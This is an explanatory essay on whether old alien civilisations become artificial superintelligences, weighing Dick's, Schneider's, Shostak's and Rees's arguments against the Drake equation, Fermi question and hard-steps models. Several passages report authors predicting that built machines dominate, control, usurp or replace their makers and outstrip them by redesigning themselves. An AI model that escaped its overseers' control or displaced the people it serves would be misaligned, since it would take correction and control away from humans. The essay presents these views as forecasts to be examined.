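# Whether alien civilisations would produce artificial superintelligence, and what such minds would have in common

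## The question and the ideas it rests on

Several astronomers and philosophers think the oldest minds in the universe, if there are any beyond Earth, are machines, though nobody has observed such a mind. They expect any biological species that learns to build computers to eventually build minds that outthink and outlast it, so anyone who met a civilisation a million years older than ours would probably meet the machines its original species built. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick called this possibility a "postbiological universe" in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003). The philosopher Susan Schneider defends the view in *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020), and names Paul Davies, Martin Rees and Seth Shostak as others who share it.

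The claim raises three questions. The first is whether civilisations tend to produce superintelligence, or whether most end, stall or decide against it first. The second is whether the minds they produced would resemble one another, given that their makers never met. The third is what follows for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which has spent most of its effort listening for radio signals from beings assumed to be roughly like us. An answer to one does not settle the others. Even if every old civilisation produced superintelligence, the goals of those minds might all differ, and we might still be unable to detect any of them.

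### Superintelligent and postbiological

A superintelligence, in roughly the sense the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word in 2014, is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in virtually every kind of thinking. This breadth, as IEEE's *hyper intelligence* notes, rules out systems that beat people only at a bounded set of tasks, so an unbeatable chess program does not qualify. The definition does not require the mind to run on silicon. An entry on the EA Forum allows for a biological superintelligence, produced by genetic engineering for instance, and for minds that surpass humans through speed or numbers rather than the quality of their thinking.

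"Postbiological" describes a mind or civilisation whose thinking no longer depends on naturally evolved bodies and brains. Schneider explains in Nautilus that she prefers the word to "artificial" because the contrast between biological and synthetic is not very sharp. Her example is a creature that becomes superintelligent by enhancing its own neurons, which would be postbiological even though many people would hesitate to call it an AI. Dick uses the term more narrowly, for a universe in which most intelligence has passed from flesh and blood to AI. The difference matters for any argument that a civilisation consists of machines because it is very old, since an old species that had only rebuilt its own brains would meet Schneider's definition but not Dick's. An artificial successor is a machine mind that replaces or outlasts the species that made it.

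A mind can be postbiological without being superintelligent. For example, a faithful computer copy of an ordinary human brain would be no cleverer than the original.

### The Drake equation

The usual starting point for estimating how many civilisations share the Galaxy with us is an equation that the radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote in 1961, to structure a meeting at Green Bank in West Virginia:

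$$N = R_* \times f_p \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_c \times L$$

Here $N$ is the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that emit detectable signals at a given time. The product of the first six terms is the rate at which such civilisations appear. Multiplying that rate by the time each one stays detectable gives $N$.

| Term | Meaning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $R_*$ | Stars formed in the Galaxy each year | Measured, within a factor of several |
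| $f_p$ | Fraction of stars with planets | Measured, close to 1 |
| $n_e$ | Planets per such star with an environment suitable for life | Partly measured |
| $f_l$ | Fraction of those planets on which life starts | Guess |
| $f_i$ | Fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves | Guess |
| $f_c$ | Fraction of intelligent species that develop detectable technology | Guess |
| $L$ | Years for which a civilisation stays detectable | Guess |

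For star formation, *The Fermi paradox* (2022) uses about 1.9 solar masses a year, or roughly four new stars, while Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, cite recent estimates between 2 and 16. In 1961, nobody knew what fraction of stars had planets. *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective* (2013) reported estimates tending towards 1, when astronomers had found about a thousand planets around other stars, and the count has since passed 6,000. The term $n_e$ is harder to estimate. Surveys can count rocky planets in the habitable zone, the band of distances from a star at which water could stay liquid on a planet's surface, but *The DRAKE mission* (2022) records much debate about where that band begins and ends. *The Fermi paradox* multiplies its own values for the three astronomical terms and gets about 0.05 new habitable planets a year, or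 one every twenty years.

The remaining terms of the equation have not been measured. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) uses ranges that Anders Sandberg and colleagues drew up in 2018: 0.001 to 1 for $f_i$, 0.01 to 1 for $f_c$, and 100 to 10 billion years for $L$. If we generously assume that life starts on every habitable planet, and that 0.05 such planets form each year, the low ends of those ranges give $N$ of about 0.00005, meaning that the Galaxy is almost always silent, and the high ends give about 500 million. This spread of thirteen powers of ten does not include the uncertainty about how often life begins, $f_l$, which is the least certain term of all. The distribution that Baak and Snoek reproduce has a tail of values for $N$ below $10^{-100}$. *Searching for a standard Drake equation* (2019) reasonably treats the equation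 as a way to organise ignorance rather than remove it.

Machine successors make $L$ hard to define, because it is unclear whether a civilisation has ended if its species dies out but its machines keep transmitting. Dick points out that our own civilisation, the only known case, shows only that one can stay detectable by radio for about a hundred years, and he suggests that the prevalence of AI may be critical to the true figure. Vidal and colleagues avoid the problem by redefining $L$ as the average lifetime of a technosignature, which is any observable trace of technology, such as a radio signal, waste heat or a probe. They also observe that the equation implicitly assumes civilisations stay on their home planets. A civilisation's spread across many stars could outweigh all the other factors, but the original equation has no term for it.

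### The Fermi question and the Great Filter

The Fermi question is why we see no sign of other civilisations, although the Galaxy is old enough for one to have crossed it many times. The physicist Enrico Fermi is traditionally credited with raising it over lunch in 1950, but Wright (2021), in *SETI in 2020*, notes that the idea is much older. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a traveller at a tenth of the speed of light would need about a million years to cross it. The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, and Vidal and colleagues calculate that a civilisation that never stopped travelling could have made the crossing 4,500 times in that time.

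Real exploration would be slower, because travellers have to stop, build and set off again. Vidal and colleagues cite estimates of between 50 million and a billion years for exploring the whole disc of the Galaxy, and even the longest is less than a tenth of the Galaxy's age. The argument requires only one civilisation to expand.

Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 concluded that we are alone. Dick recounts that Tipler thought the reasoning strong enough to justify abandoning SETI. The weak point is the premise that no alien visitor or relic is here. Vidal and colleagues reply that people have barely searched the solar system for probes, so not having seen any falls well short of showing that there are none. Small, quiet machines could therefore still be here, but the limited search does less to explain why we see nothing conspicuous, such as stars across the Galaxy being put to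 use.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Great Filter* (1998) that because space near us looks dead, any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically low chance of giving rise to lasting life that expands to fill the universe. He calls whatever makes the chance so low the Great Filter. It may be one step or several, such as the start of life, the evolution of complex cells or of intelligence, or something that stops technological species before they spread. The concept does not by itself identify which steps are hard, so it leaves open whether humanity has already passed them. Hanson thinks evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news, because the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the more of the filter must lie ahead.

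### Probes, energy and heat

A self-replicating probe is a machine that travels to another star, mines material there and builds copies of itself, which then do the same. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann. If every probe made two copies, the thirty-eighth generation would number about 275 billion, close to the number of stars in the Galaxy. Nobody has built one, but with such probes the original species would not need to make the journey or survive it.

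The Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, ranks civilisations by the power they use. In the continuous version that Vidal and colleagues give, a civilisation using power $P$ has the index

$$K = 2 + \tfrac{1}{10}\log_{10}(P/P_\odot)$$

where $P_\odot$ is the Sun's total output. Type I commands about $10^{16}$ watts, the scale of a planet; Type II the whole output of a star; Type III that of some ten billion stars, a sizeable part of a galaxy. Humanity used about 19.6 terawatts in 2021, which puts it at 0.67, though slightly different definitions give anything from 0.55 to 0.76. The logarithm hides the distances involved, since each whole step on the scale means ten billion times more power.

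A civilisation must give off as waste heat any energy it takes in and does not store or beam away, whatever it used the energy for, and warm objects glow in the infrared. If a shell of collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun caught all the Sun's light, it would settle at about 390 K and shine most strongly at a wavelength near 7 micrometres. An astronomer could therefore look for such a shell without knowing what its builders intended.

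A computer must release a minimum amount of heat for each bit it erases, a limit the physicist Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. Erasing a bit means forcing a memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 into one fixed state, which lowers the cell's entropy by $k \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so at temperature $T$ they must absorb at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat. Landauer's limit is $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit at 300 K, about room temperature, and a hundredth of that at 3 K, close to the present temperature of empty space. A Type II civilisation that used all its power to erase bits could therefore erase about $10^{47}$ a second at 300 K, and a hundred times as many at 3 K.

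Two facts complicate the case for computing in the cold. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so shedding the same power at 3 K takes at least a hundred million times the area needed at 300 K. The limit also applies only to erasing information, so a computer that ran reversibly, keeping enough information to undo each step, could in principle use less energy. Still, the limit holds for any machine that erases information, whoever designed it, and we can be this sure of very little else about an unknown mind.

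### What evidence exists

The evidence on these questions is limited to one civilisation, the AI systems it has built, one tree of life, and searches of the sky that have found no confirmed sign of alien technology.

Researchers dispute how much we can infer from a single civilisation. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that life on Earth carries no information about how easily life starts, because observers can only find themselves on a planet where it did start. Baak and Snoek disagree. Following Daniel Whitmire, they assess the probability of life on Earth as it stood before life began, and so count humanity's existence as evidence. If a model predicts an average of $n$ communicating civilisations in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-n}$. They discard models in which this chance is below 5 per cent, which means $n$ is under 0.051. The share of their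 sampled Drake estimates that predict fewer than one civilisation in the observable universe then drops from 26 to 2.4 per cent. For the Galaxy alone, the share drops only from 48 to 32 per cent.

Carter's side answers that if the universe continues far beyond the part we can observe, civilisations will arise somewhere even when $n$ is tiny, and anyone counting civilisations will belong to one of them. Even if Baak and Snoek are right, their result concerns only how many civilisations exist. We cannot tell how civilisations usually turn out from our own single, unfinished case, which has not yet produced an artificial successor.

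All known life belongs to one family tree, which limits what biology can contribute. Octopuses and crows evolved clever behaviour separately, and such cases are useful evidence of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve the same trait independently. But both animals inherited nerve cells from shared ancestors, and every known organism uses much the same genetic machinery. Astrobiologists have suggested looking on Earth for a "shadow biosphere" with a separate origin and a different biochemistry, as Vidal and colleagues mention, but nobody has found one.

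Some AI systems already surpass human experts at particular kinds of thinking, though none yet does so at virtually all of them. AI systems are also the only minds, if "minds" is the right word, that people can build in quantity, take apart and compare. But humans designed them all, trained many of them on overlapping collections of human writing, and run them on similar chips. Similarities between two systems may therefore reflect something general about minds or only their common origins, which an alien machine would not share.

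Breakthrough Listen, the largest search for alien signals so far, has reported no confirmed detection. The first signal to pass all its filters proved to be of human origin, according to *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026). Two more recent results are unresolved. *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention* (Starr, 2026) describes a narrowband signal from the direction of the red dwarf K2-155. *Oamenii de știință care caută forme de viață extraterestre* (Adevărul) reports that astronomers have yet to establish the origin of 25 "signals of interest" detected by the Allen Telescope Array in California.

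## The case that old civilisations become artificial

The idea that old civilisations become artificial goes back at least to 1966, six years after Frank Drake's first radio search for alien signals. Its defenders have argued ever since that other civilisations, if they exist, are probably much older than ours, and that technology changes much faster than bodies do. Both claims are reasonable, but they imply that artificial minds are the most common kind only if machine successors also last a very long time, and there is almost no evidence about how long they would last.

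### How the view developed

In *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966), Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway warned that any biological society that builds very clever machines "must resign itself to being completely dominated and controlled" by them. The only way they saw to avoid this, Dick recounts, was to keep the machines much less intelligent than their makers and regularly destroy them or clear their memories. In Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quoted their assertion that a digital computer can think by any explicit definition of thinking. Clarke called the requirement that the definition be explicit "the joker", because there are almost as many definitions as thinkers, but he too expected machines to overtake people.

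The astronomers Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan published *Intelligent Life in the Universe* in the same year, and its last chapter dealt with AI and galactic civilisations. They noted that long-lived machines might find interstellar radio conversations worthwhile, whereas creatures that live for decades would find them too slow. According to Dick, the rest of the book, which assumed biological aliens, overshadowed both this chapter and MacGowan and Ordway's work, and SETI continued to focus on biological aliens for the next forty years.

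Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, thought many alien species would probably develop advanced AI. He held that thinking is a property of highly organised patterns, whatever their material, so other species can build what humans can. Time's *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's* predicted that humanity's successor would probably be made of silicon and, by analogy with the history of life, would arrive in about a million years. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), expected machines as complex as people within a century. He thought the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and that we could take pride in them. His date is earlier because he treated the change as engineering, and the later writers discussed here have done the same.

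The physicist Paul Davies and the SETI Institute astronomer Seth Shostak raised the possibility in books of the 1990s, and Dick gave it a full argument in 2003. In 2015 Davies and the astronomer Martin Rees chaired a symposium on the subject. The SETI Institute's *Introduction* includes essays by Davies, Rees, Schneider and Shostak. Gale, Wandel and Hill restated the view in *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology* (2019), suggesting that older civilisations may long ago have passed the point at which computers overtake brains. The number of supporters is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on one another. Schneider takes her figures for the age of civilisations from Dick, and Dick takes much of his account of AI from Moravec.

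### Dick's three premises

Dick argues that the oldest civilisations could be billions of years old, that technological civilisations last more than a century and probably much longer, and that cultural evolution eventually overtakes biological evolution and produces something beyond biological intelligence. If so, the universe is probably postbiological in his sense. He assumes no more than ordinary SETI does about how often intelligence evolves.

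The premise about age has good support from astronomy. Dick starts from a universe 13.7 billion years old. The first Sun-like stars formed within about a billion years, by which time earlier stars had made enough heavy elements for rocky planets. He allows another five billion years for intelligence to evolve, roughly as long as it took here, which puts the first intelligent species about 7.5 billion years ago. For our Galaxy he estimates four to five billion years ago. Other astronomers reached comparable figures by different methods. Mario Livio worked from the period when stars were making carbon fastest and put the first civilisations 3.7 billion years ago. Nikolai Kardashev got six to eight billion years from cosmological models, and Ray Norris got 1.7 billion by assuming that civilisations die when their stars do.

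Dick concludes from these figures that the maximum age lies between 1.7 and 8 billion years. The low end does not really belong in the range, since Norris estimated the median age of civilisations and the others estimated when the first could have appeared. Removing it would strengthen the premise, and Dick is right that an error of a billion years would make no difference to his argument. But the figures show only how much time has been available. Whether any civilisation has survived to use it depends on $L$.

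Dick admits that estimates of $L$ beyond our own century of radio depend on optimism or pessimism. Sagan and Drake usually assumed about a million years, and even some pessimists allowed 10,000. Dick doubts that a nuclear war would end civilisation everywhere, and he bases his limit on natural disasters. An impact large enough to bring down civilisation might occur every 300,000 years, and extinctions like the one that killed the dinosaurs come tens of millions of years apart. A species that could not prevent such disasters might therefore last anywhere from a century to tens of millions of years. If it could prevent them, or had self-sufficient settlements in space, he thinks $L$ could approach the billions of years that astronomy allows. He also cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave humanity a 70 per cent chance of lasting five more centuries and thought that, if it survived that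 long, it could last millions of years.

The premise about culture is the hardest to support. Dick concedes that social scientists have no accepted theory of how culture evolves on Earth, and that even a good theory might not let us predict our own future, let alone that of aliens. He therefore extrapolates from current trends, using a rule he calls the Intelligence Principle. According to this principle, "the maintenance, improvement and perpetuation of knowledge and intelligence" is the main driver of cultural evolution, and "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved".

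Dick believes the principle mainly because of competition. Human ancestors with larger brains outcompeted other hominids, and he expects more intelligent societies to outcompete others in the same way, so a society that passes up the chance to increase its intelligence does so "at its own peril". Since the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years and its structure limits what genetic engineering can add, he expects most of the improvement to come from AI. He also assumes that machines can match human intelligence. Many philosophers disputed this when he wrote, and he replied that the assumption becomes safer the longer a civilisation has to work on the problem.

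A state that refuses to build cleverer machines may lose to a rival that builds them, but a species with a single government, or one whose states could enforce a common ban, would not face that pressure. Dick grants that Moravec and others may underestimate the moral resistance to replacing one's own species, but he thinks this resistance may weaken in the long term. Miletić (2015), in *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future*, adopts the Intelligence Principle but concedes that we cannot predict whether an alien culture would reject a postbiological future on religious or philosophical grounds.

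Suppose a species bans artificial successors, and the chance that somebody defeats the ban is 1 per cent in any given century. The chance that it holds for 10,000 years is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 per cent. The chance that it holds for 100,000 years is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. A ban therefore has to be almost perfect to last on astronomical timescales. But this calculation assumes that the risk never falls, and a civilisation that had kept a ban for 10,000 years might have become very good at keeping it.

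Even if intelligence always improves, it does not follow that machines replace their makers. A species could enhance its own brains, or keep its machines as tools, as MacGowan and Ordway suggested. Dick expects replacement all the same, and he expects it early. He counts $L$ from the start of the electronic computer age, which on Earth nearly coincided with the start of radio, and divides it into three stages:

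| $L$ | Stage | Who Dick expects to find |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 years | Biological | Beings at a level comparable to ours |
| 100 to 1,000 years | Machine–biology hybrid | Cyborgs and genetically engineered people |
| Over 1,000 years | Postbiological | Advanced artificial intelligence |

The boundaries between Dick's stages come from forecasts that AI researchers made for Earth around 2000, applied to all other civilisations. Earth's first electronic computers date from the 1940s, so we are near the end of his biological stage.

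### One biological civilisation in a million

Dick goes on to estimate how rare civilisations like ours are. He takes the biological phase of a technological civilisation to last about a thousand years and sets it against the billion or so years over which intelligence has had time to develop:

$$\frac{10^3}{10^9} = 10^{-6}$$

On this estimate, only one civilisation in a million is biological. The figure is correct if two very different assumptions hold, that every civilisation produces an artificial successor and that every successor lasts a billion years.

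Suppose technological civilisations appear at a steady rate of $r$ a year, and each spends $B$ years on average in its biological phase. At any moment there are then $rB$ biological civilisations. Suppose also that a fraction $p$ of them make a successor, which lasts $T$ years on average, so that at any moment there are $rpT$ artificial ones. The rate $r$ cancels, and the share of existing civilisations that are artificial is

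$$\frac{pT}{pT + B}$$

Nobody has measured $p$, $T$ or $B$, but trying different values shows which of them matter most:

| Chance of making a successor ($p$) | Successor's lifetime ($T$) | Biological phase ($B$) | Artificial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 billion years | 1,000 years | 99.9999% |
| 1% | 1 billion years | 10,000 years | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1 billion years | 10,000 years | 91% |
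| 1% | 1 million years | 10,000 years | 50% |
| 100% | 10,000 years | 10,000 years | 50% |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 10,000 years | 1% |

The top row shows Dick's case. If only one civilisation in a hundred makes a successor, and the successors last a billion years, 99.9 per cent of existing civilisations are still artificial. If the successors last only 10,000 years, the share falls to 1 per cent. The high share in Dick's case therefore comes mostly from the successors' longevity. The same thing happens in a hospital where, of every hundred patients admitted, ninety-nine stay for a day and one stays for a year. The long-stay patients eventually fill nearly four-fifths of the occupied beds.

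Artificial civilisations outnumber biological ones whenever $p$ is larger than $B/T$. If the biological phase lasts 10,000 years and the successor lasts a billion, $p$ only has to exceed one in 100,000. So someone could believe that nearly every technological species dies out, stagnates or decides against AI, and still expect most existing civilisations to be machines. For the same reason, even if most existing civilisations are artificial, a young civilisation such as ours may still be unlikely to produce a successor.

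Because $B$ is an average, a few very long-lived biological civilisations would raise it enormously. If 1 per cent of species stayed biological and lasted a billion years, $B$ would be about ten million years, and the artificial share in the second row would drop from 99.9 per cent to 50. Dick's own reasons for thinking $L$ could be very long, such as settlements in space, would apply to biological species as well as to machines. His estimate therefore needs the premise about culture after all, because it holds only if hardly any civilisation both survives for a very long time and stays biological.

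The formula also assumes that civilisations have been appearing for longer than $T$, which Dick's four to five billion years for our Galaxy would allow. Because $r$ cancels, the share is the same however many civilisations the Galaxy has produced. If $r$ is small enough, artificial civilisations may make up 99.9 per cent of the expected total even though the Galaxy contains none.

### Why the biological phase might be short

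Schneider, Shostak, Rees and Davies all hold that $B$ is small and $T$ is large, though for somewhat different reasons.

In her SETI Institute essay, Schneider argues that once a society can contact others across space, it is only a few hundred years from moving from biology to AI. She calls this the short window observation. When she wrote, humans had been using radio for about 120 years and already had digital computers everywhere and the first medical brain implants. If other civilisations are millions or billions of years older than ours, she continues, most of them would have passed through the window long ago, and many would be superintelligent by our standards. Her argument needs this point about age because, as she acknowledges, the short window shows at most that a society becomes postbiological.

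Finally, she observes that silicon appears to be a better medium for thought than brain tissue. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while transistors in a modern processor switch billions of times a second. Human attention works largely in sequence and holds about seven items at once. The skull and the body's energy supply limit the number of neurons, whereas a computer can fill a building. She adds in Nautilus that people can back up an AI, modify it, or run copies in several places at once.

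Speed is a poor measure of thinking, as Schneider partly concedes when she mentions that the brain makes up for slow neurons by running many in parallel. Size is a poor measure too. Gale and colleagues point out that elephants have more than twice as many neurons as people, and that bees navigate, communicate and build with about a million. They conclude that programming matters at least as much as capacity. Energy use is a better argument for hardware. Freitas estimated in 1979 that a neuron uses about $3 \times 10^{-12}$ joules for each simple yes-or-no operation, which is roughly a billion times Landauer's limit at room temperature. The comparison is crude, because a neuron may do more than one bit's worth of work when it fires, but it suggests that physics allows computation with far less energy than the brain uses. An alien brain might be better than ours, but any animal still has to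 feed, cool and carry its brain.

Schneider also offers a weaker conclusion. Even if most alien civilisations are biological, she argues, the most intelligent ones may be artificial, and we may meet machines first because they are durable and travel better. This conclusion is easier to defend because it requires only a few civilisations to make artificial successors.

Shostak argues mainly from timescales. In remarks to Motherboard, reproduced in Gizmodo's *If We Ever Meet Aliens, They'll Probably Be Robots*, he estimated that computers follow radio within fifty years and that AI probably follows computers in another fifty to a hundred. Shostak (2017), in *Introduction*, allows a century or two from radio to machines with general intelligence. A search aimed at habitable planets may therefore be chasing "a very short-lived prey", as Shostak (2009) puts it in *What ET Will Look Like and Why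 We Should Care*.

Shostak's SETI Institute essay argues that, if Earth is typical, a civilisation develops general AI within a few centuries of inventing radio. Improvements to biological brains cannot keep pace with it. AI can redesign itself, so it soon outstrips its makers, and it has no fixed lifespan because it can repair itself. The essay concludes that AI becomes the dominant intelligence in any society that has gone even slightly beyond the ability to send signals into space. Shostak adds that any machines we could find today must be good at surviving, because selection leaves only those that have lasted until this late in the history of the universe.

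Self-repair is the critical step in the arithmetic above, because the whole result depends on $T$. A machine that replaces its own parts could plausibly outlast any animal. But people have been building electronic computers for only about eighty years, and all of them rely on factories and power supplies run by humans. A successor that could repair every part it has could still be destroyed by a war or a design error.

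In The Conversation's *Why extraterrestrial intelligence is more likely to be artificial than biological*, Rees argues that organic civilisations last millennia at most, while their electronic descendants could last billions of years. He also argues that planets would not develop in step. Life that lags behind ours would send no signals, while life around older stars may have begun a billion years or more before ours. We would therefore be very unlikely to catch another species in the "brief sliver of time" before machines took over. In his SETI Institute essay, Rees says people disagree mainly about whether the change will take decades or centuries, but the argument holds either way because both are very short compared with a billion years.

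Rees concludes that there may be more civilisations than the usual estimates of $L$ imply, most of them artificial. With the values in the second row of the table, the total is $r(B + pT)$, about a thousand times what it would be if no civilisation left a successor. A larger total also makes it harder to explain why we see none of them.

In the SETI Institute collection, Davies says he thinks "emotion-bound" biological intelligence is likely to be short-lived, both because it may destroy itself and because it is only a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. He writes that a civilisation that had lasted ten million years would almost certainly be dominated by designed and manufactured systems. The first reason can work against the second, because a species that destroys itself before building a successor never becomes artificial. His view also depends on alien life existing, and he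 argues in the same essay that life might have only an infinitesimal chance of starting on an Earth-like planet.

### Earth as the one data point

Nearly every number in these arguments comes from Earth's history. Shostak's fifty years from radio to computers is the interval between the 1890s and the 1940s. Dick's five billion years for the evolution of intelligence, Rees's millennia of organic civilisation and Schneider's short window also come from it. Schneider replies that we should learn from human civilisation because it is the only one we know of, and that it takes no great leap to suppose others would also develop technology to improve their intelligence and their chances of survival. This is a fair reason to take the human case seriously, but it leaves open how much that case should change our estimate of the probability that other civilisations would do the same.

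Earth has not yet produced a superintelligence, though many researchers think it is close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this somewhat below 50 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the trends behind such forecasts because data from OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI manages in real work are much shorter than the forecasts imply.

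Suppose the faster forecast is right and superintelligence does follow. The interval from radio would be about 130 years, well inside Shostak's century or two. To see what this would say about other civilisations, let $p$ for the moment be the chance that a technological civilisation produces superintelligence, and treat every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. The average is then 1/2. The probability that a single civilisation succeeds is $p$ itself, so after one success the larger values count for more, in proportion to $p$, and the new average is

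$$\int_0^1 p \cdot 2p \, dp = \frac{2}{3}$$

The estimate rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and there is still one chance in four that fewer than half of civilisations succeed. How much a single success raises the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. If we had instead spread our belief evenly over powers of ten, from one in a million up to one, the same success would have raised the estimate from 7 per cent to 50 per cent.

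Even this overstates the evidence, because Earth is not a randomly chosen civilisation. People tend to ask whether civilisations become artificial once they can already see AI coming. MacGowan and Ordway raised the question about twenty years after the first electronic computers. A species that had radio but destroyed itself before it built computers, or never adopted them, would be much less likely to raise it. We can write $p = a \times s$, where $a$ is the chance that a technological civilisation gets as far as seeing AI coming, and $s$ is the chance that it then succeeds. If only civilisations at that stage ask the question, a success on Earth would be evidence about $s$ but not about $a$. The selection is not complete, since the novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863, before radio, that machines were gaining ground on people. But it is strong enough that we should hesitate to treat our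 own progress as a fair sample.

A superintelligence is also not an artificial successor until it outlasts the species that made it. People might instead keep control of it, or it might fail along with them. Even if Earth produced a successor, we would learn nothing at that point about $T$, which mostly determines the size of the artificial share, because the successor would be zero years old.

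## The case that few civilisations get that far

Before artificial superintelligence can arise on a planet, life must start there and become intelligent. The intelligent species must be able to make machines, and must keep improving its technology for long enough. It must then choose to build minds greater than its own, and survive until it has done so. Sceptics argue that nearly every planet fails at one of these steps, and some add that a machine civilisation might not remain a machine civilisation.

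### Intelligence may be rare

Carter's 1983 argument that intelligent life is rare starts from a coincidence. People appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in all. Biology sets the first figure and nuclear physics the second, so they could easily have differed by a factor of a thousand, but they differ only by a factor of about two.

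*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out Carter's reasoning. Carter compared the Sun's lifetime with the average time intelligence would need to evolve if the Sun never burned out. If that average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If the two were about the same, the match would be a coincidence. If the average were much longer, most planets would lose their sun before intelligence evolved, and the few exceptions would tend to produce observers late, because they needed so much of the time available. Carter preferred this last possibility because it makes our late arrival unsurprising, but it also implies that planets like ours hardly ever produce intelligent life.

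He blamed the delay on what he later called hard steps. In his *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) a hard step is an essential stage of evolution that is "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose a planet needs $n$ such steps in order, with average waiting times $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n$, all much longer than the time $t$ the planet has. The chance that it completes them all is roughly

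$$P(t) \approx \frac{t^n}{n!\; w_1 w_2 \cdots w_n}$$

If there are five hard steps, and each takes on average ten times as long as the planet has, about one planet in 12 million completes them all. Among the planets that succeed, the last of $n$ hard steps falls on average at a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the available time. With a single hard step, that is halfway through, which fits Carter's original figures. But in later models of the Earth, plants die of heat or lack of carbon dioxide in one to two billion years, long before the Sun burns out. If a billion years are left, we arrived 82 per cent of the way through, close to the 83 per cent expected with five hard steps.

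The waiting times cancel out of the formula when we look only at planets that succeeded, so we cannot use our own timing to distinguish steps that one planet in ten would complete from steps that one in a trillion would. Even if Carter was right that intelligence is rare, his method doesn't show how rare it is.

Mills and colleagues examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and humans. They grant that these fit the model quite well. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are roughly evenly spaced, as the model predicts, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years.

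They doubt, however, that a step must be improbable just because it seems to have happened only once. The first lineage to make it may have filled the available niche and shut out later ones, or other lineages may have made it and died out without trace. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a working organ of photosynthesis. Then they recognised that the ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had done the same thing separately about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of its kind are known, and nobody would know about them if they had lived and died out a billion years ago.

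Mills and colleagues argue that humans appeared late because the planet could not support them earlier. Oxygen was at most a trace gas for the first half of the Earth's history, and it settled near its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of that history had passed. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen to live anywhere permanently, so nothing with our needs could have thrived much earlier. On this account, intelligence may be likely to evolve once conditions allow it.

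This is a good reason to doubt Carter's inference, though Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted it. Oxygen cannot explain the timing of the first two steps, because life and photosynthesis both began without it. The new account also moves part of the coincidence from biology to geology, since we still have to explain why an atmosphere takes nearly as long to fill with oxygen as the planet has before its star overheats it. Mills and colleagues accept that if the rise of oxygen was itself a lucky accident, a geological version of the hard-steps model survives. Telescopes may settle the matter by showing how many old Earth-like planets have oxygen-rich air. Most should if there are no hard steps, but hardly any should if oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is a hard step.

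Someone who rejects Carter's reasoning can still take seriously the possibility that civilisations are rare. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) showed this in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* by changing how the Drake equation is used. Most users multiply together a single best guess for each term. The paper illustrates the problem with a toy galaxy of 100 billion stars, where the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to the midpoint of 0.1 gives a product of one in a billion and about 100 expected civilisations, so the chance of finding none is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead leaves the galaxy empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few small draws are enough to make the product tiny.

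They then did the same with the real equation. One version recombined values that earlier writers had published for each term. Another used the researchers' own ranges. Their range for how often life starts had a standard deviation of fifty powers of ten. Finally, they adjusted the result to account for nobody having detected an alien civilisation.

| Basis of the calculation | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
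|---|---|---|
| Published values, recombined at random | 30% | 10% |
| The researchers' own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Their own ranges, adjusted for the lack of detections | 53–99.6% | 39–85% |

With their own ranges, before the adjustment, the average number of civilisations in the Galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. A minority of very crowded possible galaxies pulls up the average. Someone could therefore correctly expect millions of civilisations on average and still think there are probably none.

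The range in the last row is so wide because it depends on which observation we use as evidence. Finding nothing at a thousand sampled stars raises the 52 per cent only to 53, whereas the apparent absence of settlers anywhere near us raises it to 99.6. That absence also cuts the median estimate of how often life starts by a factor of about $10^{37}$, but barely changes the median estimate of how long civilisations last. Sandberg and colleagues therefore think our failure to find aliens is mainly evidence that life is rare, and only weak evidence that civilisations die young.

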